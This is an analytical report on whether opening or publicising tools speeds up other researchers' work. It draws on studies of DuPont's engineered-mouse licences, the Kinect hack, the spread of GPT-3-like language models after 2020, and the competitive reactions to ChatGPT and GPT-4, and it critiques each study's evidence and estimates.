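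After the agreements, the DuPont mice received 30 per cent more citations a year than expected from the comparison mice. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years after the two-year gap and 43 per cent from the fourth year on. It was 47 per cent for Cre-lox mice, which had been harder to get, and 27 per cent for Oncomice. The increase in citations from high-impact journals was 41 per cent, so the extra papers were not mostly minor ones.

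Aghion's lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016) include a stricter test that lets the DuPont mice follow their own trend. The immediate rise in citations then shrinks to about 15 per cent, with weaker statistical support, and citations grow by about a further 5 per cent a year. Together, these increases compound to about 46 per cent over five years, so there is still a long-run effect. The DuPont mice showed no significant trend of their own before the agreements, which is reassuring.

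But a gradual change is harder to attribute to a single event than a sudden one. Cre-lox can do things that the older knock-out method can't, and biologists may have come to appreciate them in the same years regardless of the licence terms. With only 28 Cre-lox mice in the sample, a few popular strains could also have a large effect on the results.

### Newcomers and new subjects

Murray and colleagues were less interested in the number of papers than in who wrote them and what they were about. They sorted the citations to each mouse by whether the senior author, institution, journal or subject keyword had appeared in citations to that mouse in an earlier year. The table combines their estimates for authors and institutions with Aghion's for keywords and journals.

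| Feature of the citing paper | Change if new to that mouse | Change if seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Subject keyword | +26% | −8% (not significant) |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

Newcomers account for most of the increase. In the whole sample, a mouse received about 11.7 citations a year from new senior authors and 3.9 from returning ones. If the DuPont mice had the same mix, newcomers wrote about nine in ten of the extra papers, based on the percentages in the table.

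The keyword figures are the best evidence that the subjects became more varied. If researchers had just written more papers of the same kind, the familiar keywords would have become more common too, but they didn't. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), charts articles from 1992 to 1994. Papers that cited the knock-out articles added fewer new keywords over time, which is normal, but those that cited the Cre-lox and Onco articles began adding more again after 1999.

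However, an author counts as new the first time they cite a particular mouse. A geneticist with ten years' experience of knock-out mice would count as new on first citing a Cre-lox strain, and so would a cancer specialist who had used five Oncomice and then cited a sixth. The result therefore doesn't measure how many people entered mouse research from outside.

Papers using Cre-lox mice increased in basic science journals, while papers using Oncomice increased in applied journals. Murray and colleagues had expected this difference. Biologists could already get Oncomice but risked trouble with DuPont if they moved toward a commercial application, so the agreement mainly removed a deterrent to applied work. With Cre-lox mice, the obstacle was getting the animals at all.

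### Why giving a tool away might discourage invention

An old argument against openness in the economics of patents is that it discourages basic research. When one researcher makes a basic discovery and another turns it into a product, openness gives the first less of the reward and the second more.

Murray and colleagues accept this but add an opposing effect, because an open discovery is more likely to reach someone who wants to develop it. In their model, an academic who could take the next step on an idea chooses to do so with probability α and succeeds with probability p, so the idea advances with probability αp. Openness lets an academic from another project notice the idea and, with probability φ, take it up if the first one doesn't, which raises the chance of progress to [α + (1 − α)φ]p. If α is 0.5, p is 0.2 and φ is 0.4, the chance rises from 10 to 14 per cent. The gain is largest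 where researchers choose their own subjects, because a company can order someone to take the next step.

In the published version of the study, Murray and colleagues (2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This matters for the dispute about openness because a release that sped up follow-on research but greatly reduced the supply of new tools might eventually slow a field down.

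The finding concerns only new strains of mouse, most of them presumably made by academics who wanted publications more than licence fees. It doesn't show whether a company like DuPont would still pay to develop the next Cre-lox. The agreements also excluded commercial users, who could have been the more valuable customers, so an AI developer that opens its best model to everyone, including companies, gives up more than DuPont did.

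### Were the extra papers new?

Murray and colleagues write that biologists put off by DuPont's restrictions had worked on other projects instead. If so, some of those projects presumably lost researchers when the restrictions ended. A biologist who took up a Cre-lox mouse in 2000 may have dropped a knock-out study to do it, in which case the new work replaced other research rather than adding to it.

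The study counts papers by mouse, not by researcher, so it doesn't show what newcomers worked on before. If they had left research on the comparison knock-out mice, rough arithmetic suggests that the fall in citations to those mice would be too small to notice. The 130 DuPont mice averaged about 12 to 15 citations a year each, so a 30 per cent increase is about 500 citations a year. The knock-out mice received about 40,000. If all 500 extra citations replaced citations to knock-out mice, knock-out citations would fall by little more than 1 per cent, and the estimated effect would be about 32 per cent instead of 30.

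The 30 per cent estimate is good evidence that open access increased the use of these mice. The comparison group is so large that displacement barely distorts the estimate. For the same reason, the estimate provides almost no information about displacement, so it is compatible with any amount of growth in mouse research as a whole, including none.

The theoretical model doesn't settle this either. In its simplest version, academics who take up someone else's idea would otherwise be doing enjoyable work with no chance of success, so nothing of value is lost when they switch, but real biologists with a laboratory to run usually have other worthwhile work to do.

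### The Kinect hack

Microsoft launched Kinect on 4 November 2010 so that people could play games by moving their bodies. On the same day Adafruit, a maker of electronics kits, offered $1,000 for an open-source driver, software that would let other devices read the sensor's data. Microsoft responded that it would work with law enforcement to stop tampering, and Adafruit doubled the prize. Héctor Martín, a Spanish computer science student who didn't own the console, won it on 11 November. Within ten days, Microsoft had announced that it would not take legal action.

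Before Kinect, engineers who wanted a machine to follow movement had two main options. They could write software to work out depth from ordinary flat pictures, which was slow and prone to error. Or they could buy a camera that measured depth directly, but its images were coarse, sensitive to lighting and still needed a good deal of custom programming. Kinect produced better images and did much of the processing itself, so for most indoor scenes a novice could do what had required a specialist. It worked badly in bright sunlight.

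Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, examined what happened to engineers and computer scientists, using the publications database of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to compare 2007 to 2010, before the launch, with 2011 to 2014, after it. They studied 12,549 insiders, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 outsiders, who first did so afterwards. They matched members of each group with other researchers who had similar records before the launch, including how much they published, how many co-authors they had and how varied their subjects were. They also matched outsiders on how closely their co-authors connected them to the motion-sensing field.

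Furman and Teodoridis measured variety with a program that sorts papers into topics by which words tend to occur together in their abstracts. It found about 50 topics across computer science and electrical engineering. The table gives the changes relative to the matched researchers.

| Yearly output per researcher | Insiders | Outsiders | Outsiders, leaving out motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
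| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Distinct topics | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New co-authors | +5% | +59% | +30% |
| New journals and conferences | +8% | +57% | +61% |

The increase in papers was about the same when Furman and Teodoridis weighted each paper by its citations, so Kinect did not just lead to more minor publications. Among the insiders, those who had concentrated most on motion sensing broadened their work the most. The main sample leaves out anyone who stopped publishing after 2010, so it could miss specialists who left because Kinect did their job, but the core results held when Furman and Teodoridis included the full set of authors.

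Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, used the same hack to study who joins research teams. When motion sensing became cheap, it replaced some of the motion-sensing specialists teams had needed, and specialists from other areas became more involved. Suppose a group studying infant seizures wants to analyze video as well as sound. Before Kinect, it might have needed a motion-sensing expert as a co-author. Afterwards, it could buy a sensor and bring in a different specialist instead.

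### A flaw in the outsider estimate

The 65 per cent is weaker evidence than the 9 per cent because Furman and Teodoridis identified the outsiders by what they published after the launch, but the insiders by what they had published before it. People who write a lot of papers are more likely to have written at least one on motion sensing, so the method for identifying outsiders favours people who became productive, whatever the reason.

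An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose Kinect had no effect on anyone, and 2,000 researchers had identical records up to 2010. Over the next four years, half of them write two papers each and the other half write ten. Each paper has a 1 in 100 chance of touching on motion sensing. About 96 of the prolific researchers and 20 of the others would have at least one such paper and count as outsiders. These 116 people would average 8.6 papers, 48 per cent more than the 5.8 for everyone else. Excluding their motion-sensing papers, the difference would still be 30 per cent.

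Matching doesn't solve this problem, because the two halves were identical when they were matched. The real outsiders and their matches had similar output until 2010 and separated only afterwards, but the invented researchers show the same pattern, so it doesn't rule out selection. Selection could easily account for a large part of the published estimate, depending on how much researchers' output varies from one period to the next.

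The other complication is that both studies of Kinect point to changes in collaboration. If two researchers write four papers together instead of two each alone, each researcher's count doubles but the total number of papers stays the same. Outsiders gained 59 per cent more new co-authors a year than the researchers they were matched with, so their personal totals may have grown faster than the literature did.

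Furman and Teodoridis tested for one kind of displacement. If outsiders had simply switched from their old subjects to motion sensing, their papers on other subjects should have declined, but they increased by 36 per cent. The selection problem keeps this test from being persuasive.

Their figures on new authors come closer to describing the whole field. Of the people who first appeared in the database in 2010, 1,502 published on motion sensing that year, or about 1 per cent. In 2013 the number was 2,805, or 2.4 per cent, even though the total number of new authors had fallen from about 154,000 to 119,000. This is consistent with displacement, but it doesn't prove that Kinect drew anyone away from another subject.

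The wider range of topics is also only limited evidence of broader research, because people who write more papers usually cover more topics, and the outsiders' topics grew more slowly than their papers. The evidence from the mice is stronger, since only the unfamiliar keywords increased.

The 9 per cent estimate for insiders is more reliable because it avoids the main selection problem. However, it covers only people who already had the skills and, in many cases, the expensive cameras. The effect on outsiders is probably larger, since they had more to gain, but this study can't show how much larger.

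Even a perfect estimate of Kinect's effect would not show why it helped. Kinect was cheap, it removed the need for specialist programming, and it was one of the most heavily publicised gadgets of its day. Furman and Teodoridis think the reduced need for specialist skill mattered most, partly because well-funded and poorly funded institutions both increased their output of highly cited papers. They acknowledge that they could not separate these explanations, and publicity alone may have given engineers the idea of trying motion sensing.

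### Why AI releases are harder to study

The mouse agreements are the cleanest case because DuPont controlled both patents, so nobody else could lawfully have released a substitute six months later. Without the agreements, the restrictions would have stayed in place until DuPont chose to lift them or the patents lapsed. A developer that openly releases an AI model has no such monopoly, and its rivals may be about to release something similar.

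DuPont's concession also changed the terms of access to mice that already existed, whereas AI developers often open a model on the day they announce it. Any burst of activity afterwards therefore mixes the effect of having a better model with the effect of having an open one. The mouse study would have the same problem if DuPont had invented Cre-lox in 1998 and immediately given it away. Kinect is closer to the AI case because the sensor was both new and cheap, and Furman and Teodoridis ran into this problem when they tried to separate the effect of its price from the effect of its capabilities.

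The percentages generalize even less well than the method. Even without the doubtful 65 per cent for Kinect outsiders, they range from 9 per cent for motion-sensing insiders to 47 per cent for Cre-lox mice. Furman and Teodoridis also cite an earlier study by Furman and Stern, which found that research referring to a biological material increased by 50 to 125 per cent after the material entered a public collection. The size of the effect seems to depend on how hard the tool was to get before and how many people had a use for it. In all the studies, a good part of the response comes from people who hadn't used the tool before.

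Time is the other obstacle. Most of the effect of the mouse agreements took years to appear, because biologists had to order and breed the animals, run experiments and publish, and because their early results led to further projects. An AI researcher can download a model in an afternoon and post results within weeks. But it still takes time for those results to lead to further projects, and by then the researcher will probably have moved on to a newer model.

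## GPT-3, 2020–2022: what publication and publicity did for other laboratories

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version with 124 million. It explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It then published larger versions in stages. In August, when a version with 774 million weights was out, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of that version could still change the plan for the largest. Some people thought the caution was misplaced. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the machine-learning site fast.ai, argued only the case for release, because that side had so far received little thoughtful input.

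Other people trained their own versions of GPT-2. Graduate students at Brown University reproduced it on chips that a Google programme let researchers use for free. Connor Leahy, who had little experience in the field, made a rough copy in about two weeks. Staff at MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, persuaded him not to release it by arguing that doing so would set a bad precedent. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, trained a similar model and followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect, although it didn't share OpenAI's view of the danger.

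In October 2019 Google published the weights of T5, a language model about seven times as large as the full GPT-2. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 the next month. It acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and said it had finished the staged release to give the field a test case. By then, withholding the full GPT-2 would have done little to limit access to large language models, because anyone who wanted an open one already had a substitute.

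### Two months between the paper and the publicity

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it on 28 May 2020, but not the weights or the training code. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI offered the model through a commercial service on its own servers and licensed it exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company.

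OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 in late 2019. A senior employee told Toby Shevlane, who was writing a thesis on how AI developers share their work, that the company had delayed the paper partly to avoid speeding up the development of very advanced AI. The employee doubted that a few months made much difference, and said it was stressful to wait when a rival might publish first. OpenAI also tried to avoid hype in how it wrote the paper, and skipped the blog post that usually accompanied its big results.

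GPT-3 drew little public attention at first. For six weeks, Google searches for it stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their eventual peak. They jumped after 11 July and peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from the same period and found almost none at the start, but about 900 every three hours around 20 July. In the most popular tweets, people with early access to OpenAI's service showed GPT-3 writing working software.

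So hosted access produced the publicity that the paper alone had not. Interest was also widespread. As a share of all Google searches in each place, it was highest in China, followed by South Korea, and the United States' share was 11 per cent of China's. Few people in mainland China can use Google, so the Chinese figure comes from an unusual group.

### Four routes to a similar model

Ben Cottier studied what other developers did next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Rethink Priorities published at the end of 2022. He spent about 500 hours on nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. By his own account, many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence, and some of his estimates span a factor of ten.

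Cottier distinguished four ways in which a model, or the knowledge of how to make one, reaches another group:

- Open publication, in which the developer makes the weights, code, data or method public.
- Replication, in which another group trains a model of the same design from scratch and comes within 2 per cent of the original's test scores.
- Incremental research, in which a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better model.
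- Multiple discovery, in which two groups arrive at the same result independently.

He included multiple discovery because it bears on what would have happened without OpenAI's paper.

For two years, other laboratories built models like GPT-3 almost entirely through incremental research. Cottier found nine models comparable to GPT-3 that came before Meta's OPT-175B, and none of their developers openly released the weights. DeepMind made Gopher larger than GPT-3, and AI21 Labs changed how its model split text into pieces. Cottier suspects that a company able to copy GPT-3 would rather beat it, since a copy earns less attention. The table gives his dates and judgements for the main cases, including one model that fell short.

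| Model | Developer | Training finished | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | By May 2021 | May 2021 | Perhaps equal |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | Worse |
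| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar, later revised to worse |

Cottier thought that multiple discovery played no significant part. Nobody announced a comparable model for a year after the paper, which was more than enough time to build one from scratch, so he inferred that most of the projects began after GPT-3 became known. But DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 by December 2020 and did not make it public for another twelve months, which weakens this inference. A company that was close to GPT-3 in May 2020 could also have kept its work secret.

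### How early was GPT-3?

To judge how much OpenAI had changed, Cottier estimated how much sooner GPT-3 arrived than people in the field would otherwise have expected such a model. His estimate, an average of three, was 11 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 5 to 17.

Cottier started with Epoch AI's data on the computing power used to train earlier models. He extended the trend to see when it would reach GPT-3's level, about 3 × 10²³ calculations. The answer depended on which models he included and how he drew the trend line. Five versions gave dates 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months after GPT-3's actual publication. He gave the 17-month version the most weight, and the weighted average was about 25 months.

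That method predicts when a typical language model would be as big as GPT-3, but GPT-3 was the biggest so far, so Cottier also looked at outliers. Models ten times above the trend were fairly common, and the trend was expected to reach a tenth of GPT-3's computing power in July 2020. By this estimate, GPT-3 was only two months early.

A researcher at an AI safety laboratory remarked that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories toward large language models about a year sooner.

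| Estimate | Months early | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in computing power | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the trend | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One researcher's remark | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | | | 10.9 |

The average trend accounts for more than two-thirds of the final estimate, although Cottier trusted it less than the upper range. The other two estimates average about five months. The weights, the five trend lines and the choice of a factor of ten all rest on his judgement.

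The interval also looks too narrow. Cottier put 10 months on either side of each estimate, a figure he took from the standard deviation of four of his five trend results. A range of one standard deviation on either side normally covers about two-thirds of cases, not 90 per cent. He then combined the three estimates as if their errors were independent, which shrinks the margin from 10 months to about 6. He acknowledged that two of the estimates share the same data and that the true interval should probably be wider. If all three errors moved together, the interval would run from about 1 month to 21 months.

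Some evidence favours the low end. In January 2020, four months before OpenAI's paper, Google described a chatbot called Meena that had taken more than a third as much computing power to train as GPT-3. Google therefore didn't need a huge increase in computing power to match GPT-3, but perhaps it lacked a reason to spend the money on making one general model bigger.

### What DeepMind and Google may have gained

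The 11 months describe expectations in the field, not the effect on rivals. Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He lowered this from 11 months because interest in such models had been growing since 2018 and because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 had impressed researchers as engineering but had not surprised them. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what either company had been planning.

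The best testimony comes from Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's last author. He told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models for its own AI safety research soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind then trained Gopher in November and December 2020, within seven months of OpenAI's paper.

This is evidence against the claim that DeepMind got the idea from GPT-3. GPT-3 could still have sped up the work, since an existing project can get more money and chips after a rival succeeds. But a "push" could mean two weeks or a year, and Irving gave no number.

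The evidence is thinner for Google. Turc thought somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale and that Google had the means to do it before OpenAI, but she didn't know whether it would have been a priority. Google took about 18 months to train PaLM, which is consistent with its having been less interested in scaling than DeepMind.

Cottier uses the same six-month figure twice in his series, once for the effect on DeepMind and Google and once for how long the world would have waited for another developer to reach GPT-3 if OpenAI had published nothing. He took the second figure from the first, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. The safety researcher's remark about a year is also used twice, as part of the 11-month figure and as support for the six-month one.

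He also couldn't say whether the effect came from the paper, the July publicity or talk among researchers at different companies.

Even a modest push from GPT-3 might have had lasting effects. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published a study of how best to divide computing power between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. They found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text, and they demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a much smaller model that outperformed Gopher using the same amount of computing power. The finding made later models cheaper for everybody. If GPT-3 led DeepMind to build Gopher sooner, it may have led to this finding sooner too, but nobody has shown that the study would have come later without GPT-3.

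### Megatron-LM and the diffusion cascade

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training software, which mattered because a model of that size has to be spread over many chips. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3's weights alone fill 350 gigabytes, while the NVIDIA chips OpenAI used held up to 32 gigabytes and the next generation up to 80. Training takes several times more memory than storing the weights.

NVIDIA, which sells the chips, had published code for part of this problem, called Megatron-LM, in September 2019. It had written the code to train an 8-billion-weight model based on GPT-2. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that with Megatron and enough money, a high-school student could reproduce GPT-2. In April 2021, NVIDIA researchers and others explained how to combine three ways of dividing the work across thousands of chips: splitting the arithmetic within each layer of the network, placing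 different layers on different chips, and running several copies of the model on different batches of text.

AI21 Labs, Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience, an open collaboration that trained a model called BLOOM, all used Megatron-LM code. Sid Black, who did the largest share of the work on EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, found the code frustrating and slow to adapt but "really fast" to run, and was glad to have it. NVIDIA had good reason to give the code away, since it encourages people to train models on NVIDIA's chips. It did not publish the weights of its own Megatron model, which would have let some customers use that model instead of training their own.

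Cottier calls this kind of spread a diffusion cascade. The developer keeps a model closed, but other people publish tools, data and methods that outsiders lack, and each release helps others build the next model. For instance, EleutherAI assembled a large text dataset called the Pile to train its own models, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. Cottier scored the drivers of the cascade from 1 to 5 for importance, giving open software tools a 5, details accumulating across published papers a 4, and smaller open models and open datasets a 3 each.

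His estimates of the time involved are small. He thinks that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have saved two months (1 to 6 months) and Meta two weeks (1 to 6 weeks). He estimates that lacking the data and the software to process it delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks (1 to 10 weeks).

OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Developers find good settings by running expensive trials. Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters saved a laboratory building a similar model 8 per cent of its total computing cost (range 1 to 20), after allowing for settings that other published papers would have supplied. EleutherAI copied them because it couldn't afford a search. Cottier's best guess for the time saved is two weeks in one part of his series and a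 month in its summary, so these estimates are rough.

### Why OPT-175B cost a seventh as much

By the time Meta copied GPT-3, the bill had fallen sharply. Rethink Priorities published these estimates, with 90 per cent intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
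| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the sevenfold fall probably came from a newer NVIDIA chip rather than from OpenAI's paper and the open tools that followed. The chip, which Meta used for training, could be up to six times as efficient for this work, cost about the same to rent, and would have been on sale whether or not OpenAI had published anything. Meta also appears to have kept its chips busier, at 47 per cent of their theoretical speed against 21 per cent for OpenAI, although developers measure this in different ways. Released software may have helped with that.

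DeepMind's 2022 finding offered a further saving. As an approximation, the number of calculations needed to train a model is six times its number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

calculations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations. Cottier used DeepMind's formula to find the model with the same predicted error that needs the fewest calculations. It has about 15 billion weights and learns from 1.2 trillion tokens, which takes about a third of the calculations but four times as much text. DeepMind's paper appeared too late for Meta to use, but its publication alone reduced the computation needed, without a new chip.

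### Leaders without conviction, followers without chips

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that accelerated the spread of GPT-3-like models, followed by sponsored computing and then open tools for large-scale training. He counted only things that made the work easier or more likely, and left out computing power and skilled staff in general because he treated them as necessities.

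The ranking makes more sense when the developers are separated by wealth. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. In his view, they lacked the conviction that a bigger model would be much more useful and that the gains were predictable. Publicity, unlike free software, could give them that conviction.

EleutherAI was convinced from the start that a model like GPT-3 was worth building, but it lacked chips. Software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields founded the group in July 2020 to make a public copy of GPT-3. A Google programme lent them some chips, but not enough. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, then let them train GPT-NeoX-20B without charge, because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what customers training large models would need. French research agencies supplied computing worth about €3 million for BLOOM. Cottier was 85 per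 cent confident that no academic group, very small company or independent group had developed a GPT-3-like model alone by 2022.

Money could make up for a lack of skill to some extent. Cottier thought only the top three to seven laboratories could reproduce GPT-3 with a total computing budget of about $2 million, because they waste less on failed runs and own their chips. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might be able to do it.

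Publicity has the weakest support of Cottier's three factors. Searches and tweets show that people noticed GPT-3 in July 2020, but Cottier was very uncertain whether the excitement strongly influenced any leading developer. The evidence for sponsored computing is much more direct, since EleutherAI couldn't have trained its 20-billion-weight model without chips from CoreWeave or another sponsor. But that model was worse than GPT-3, and helping a small group reach what leaders had two years earlier does little to speed up the field. Publicity could have done more if it influenced DeepMind or Google, because they were among the leading developers.

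Why EleutherAI did not replicate GPT-3 is also disputed. Cottier wrote that the group failed because it lacked chips, while EleutherAI members have said that they held back by choice. Leahy, one of its founders, had withheld his copy of GPT-2 the year before. But Black estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team could have replicated GPT-3 with enough computing, and Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, described the team as quite short of computing even for tests. Both explanations can be true, since EleutherAI was a loose collective whose members wanted different things. The fact that the project stopped short is therefore poor evidence of what its members could do.

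EleutherAI defended its own releases by arguing that withholding them was futile. Its *Why release a large language model* lists well-funded groups already acquiring such models, including NVIDIA with Megatron-LM, Microsoft with Turing-NLG, Google with Switch Transformer and Naver with HyperCLOVA. Only the first two models came before GPT-3, and both were far smaller. The others may have been responses to it, so the list shows that such models were spreading by 2021, but not how many would have existed if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 quiet.

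Cottier's method has a similar limitation. He studied projects that went ahead, which leaves out the companies that considered copying GPT-3 and decided against it. He also did not try to measure what staff at DeepMind or Google would have worked on otherwise, and a six-month speed-up in language models might have slowed some other line of AI research.

### What Meta's release opened up

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022. Its researchers complained in *OPT* (2022) that outsiders could use the few available large models only through the developers' own services, which made the models hard to study. Meta gave the weights to researchers on request and asked applicants for at least one relevant publication. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (200 to 3,000) would qualify. He thought that from then on, more people could get the weights of a GPT-3-like model through open publication than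 by having helped to build one.

Meta's researchers described OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3, and Cottier first classed it as a successful replication because its average score over 14 tests was about 2 per cent lower, just within his limit. Readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse in practice. Cottier replied that he would probably not have counted it as a replication if he had been starting the project then. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. His headline figure of 23 months from GPT-3's publication to an equally good open copy is therefore too short. The better candidate is GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which appeared in August 2022. Cottier judged it probably better than GPT-3.

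Cottier guessed that the open weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM would at least double the amount of research that needed such access, because running or fine-tuning a model costs so much less than training one. Yet he expected them to bring forward progress on practical language tasks by only half a month (0 to 2 months), partly because researchers could already test GPT-3 through OpenAI's service and GLM-130B was weeks away. He expected no significant effect on progress that comes from training on more data and computing power. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had better models of their own by then and had little to learn from the weights of models that matched the two-year-old GPT-3.

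That argument depends on the delay. Open weights that arrive two years behind the leaders are much less useful to other laboratories than those that arrive four months behind, and Cottier had seen only the two-year delay.

### How the forecasts have held up

Two of Cottier's forecasts have held up well. He was 70 per cent confident that the top three developers of language models, at that time Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would on average publish less than they had over the previous three years. Within months, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. He was also 65 per cent confident that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models. Google, which merged its main AI team with DeepMind in 2023, has published weights for a smaller family called Gemma but not for its leading Gemini models. OpenAI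 did release two open-weight models in August 2025, though they were weaker than the ones it sold.

Cottier also expected lower-resourced groups to keep pressing for access and at least one strong developer to keep granting it. He gave a 70 per cent chance that, through the end of 2027, somebody able to match the best results within a year would keep deliberately releasing models. His forecast has held comfortably so far, since Epoch AI's figures put the best open models only about four months behind the closed ones. He named Meta as the likely source, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since taken much of that role.

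In November 2022 he was 90 per cent confident that nobody could immediately download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By July 2023 that was out of date, because Meta had made Llama 2 available to the public and to most companies.

The forecasts measure openness by what developers publish, which misses part of what happened next. The leading laboratories published less about how they built their models, but they sold access to them to hundreds of millions of people. In July 2020, six weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out, a few early users had made the model famous by posting examples of code it had written. A company that sells its best model to the public shows every rival what is possible, even if it publishes nothing.

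## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023: a developer forecasts its own effect on rivals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Anyone could use it through a web page, but the model ran on OpenAI's servers, and rivals got no weights, training data or detailed paper. ChatGPT used a version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's business customers were already using, so its main novelty was that the public could talk to it.

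A product like ChatGPT saves other researchers very little work. If it speeds them up, it does so mainly through publicity and money, as GPT-3 may have done on a smaller scale. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### How rivals reacted

ChatGPT threatened Google most, since people who ask a chatbot may not need a search engine. According to *From Code Red to Code Red*, a newsletter article published three years later, Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reorganised teams and fast-tracked projects. In February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. The next day Microsoft, which had just agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI, showed a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model.

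*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examines how companies and governments can show that their promises about AI are sincere. CSET concluded that ChatGPT had created a sense of urgency inside the big technology companies, and that competitors tried to speed up or bypass their own safety and ethics reviews. Google set up a fast track called the "green lane". CSET thought this looked strikingly like the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. Helen Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board when the study was published.

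Most of these reactions concern product launches. Google already had the chatbot Meena and, since 2021, its successor LaMDA, but hadn't opened either to the general public. ChatGPT's clearest effect on Google was to speed up the release of something Google could already build, which doesn't count as indirect acceleration.

Research could still follow, because a company that competes with ChatGPT needs a better model next year and so has a reason to give its researchers more chips. Google announced Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, in December 2023. But the company had trained PaLM a year before ChatGPT came out, and would surely have trained a successor anyway. Any estimate of how much sooner Gemini arrived because of ChatGPT is guesswork. Some of the people who built Gemini presumably also came from other AI research.

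Google later put pressure on OpenAI in turn. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red" and told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Axios' *AI+* (2025) named Google, investors and ChatGPT's users as the three sources of pressure on him.

### What OpenAI asked its forecasters

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and what the developer has done about them. Section 2.12 of the *GPT-4 System Card*, "Acceleration", is only a few paragraphs long. It is a rare case of a developer trying to predict, before a launch, how the launch would affect everyone else.

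OpenAI defined acceleration risk as the danger that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward advanced AI. Only the last of these is indirect acceleration. A launch could badly weaken rivals' safety reviews without making their next model arrive sooner, and most of ChatGPT's documented effects are of this kind.

The footnotes give the sources of this worry. One quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Another footnote cites *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful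 AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger can rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, as they do from a public launch, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

OpenAI recruited what it called expert forecasters to predict how changing the launch's timing or publicity, or the way it sold the model, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration. According to a footnote, their expertise lay in their record in forecasting competitions, so they were not necessarily specialists in AI.

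The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The two that OpenAI named were delaying GPT-4's release by another six months and launching it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI did not report a forecast for different ways of selling the model.

OpenAI then cast doubt on the second suggestion, saying recent launches had taught it that quiet communications may not help much, particularly when the public can easily try a new capability. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT fits, since OpenAI had presented it as a modest preview and it became a sensation anyway. GPT-3 had also caught on after a low-key paper.

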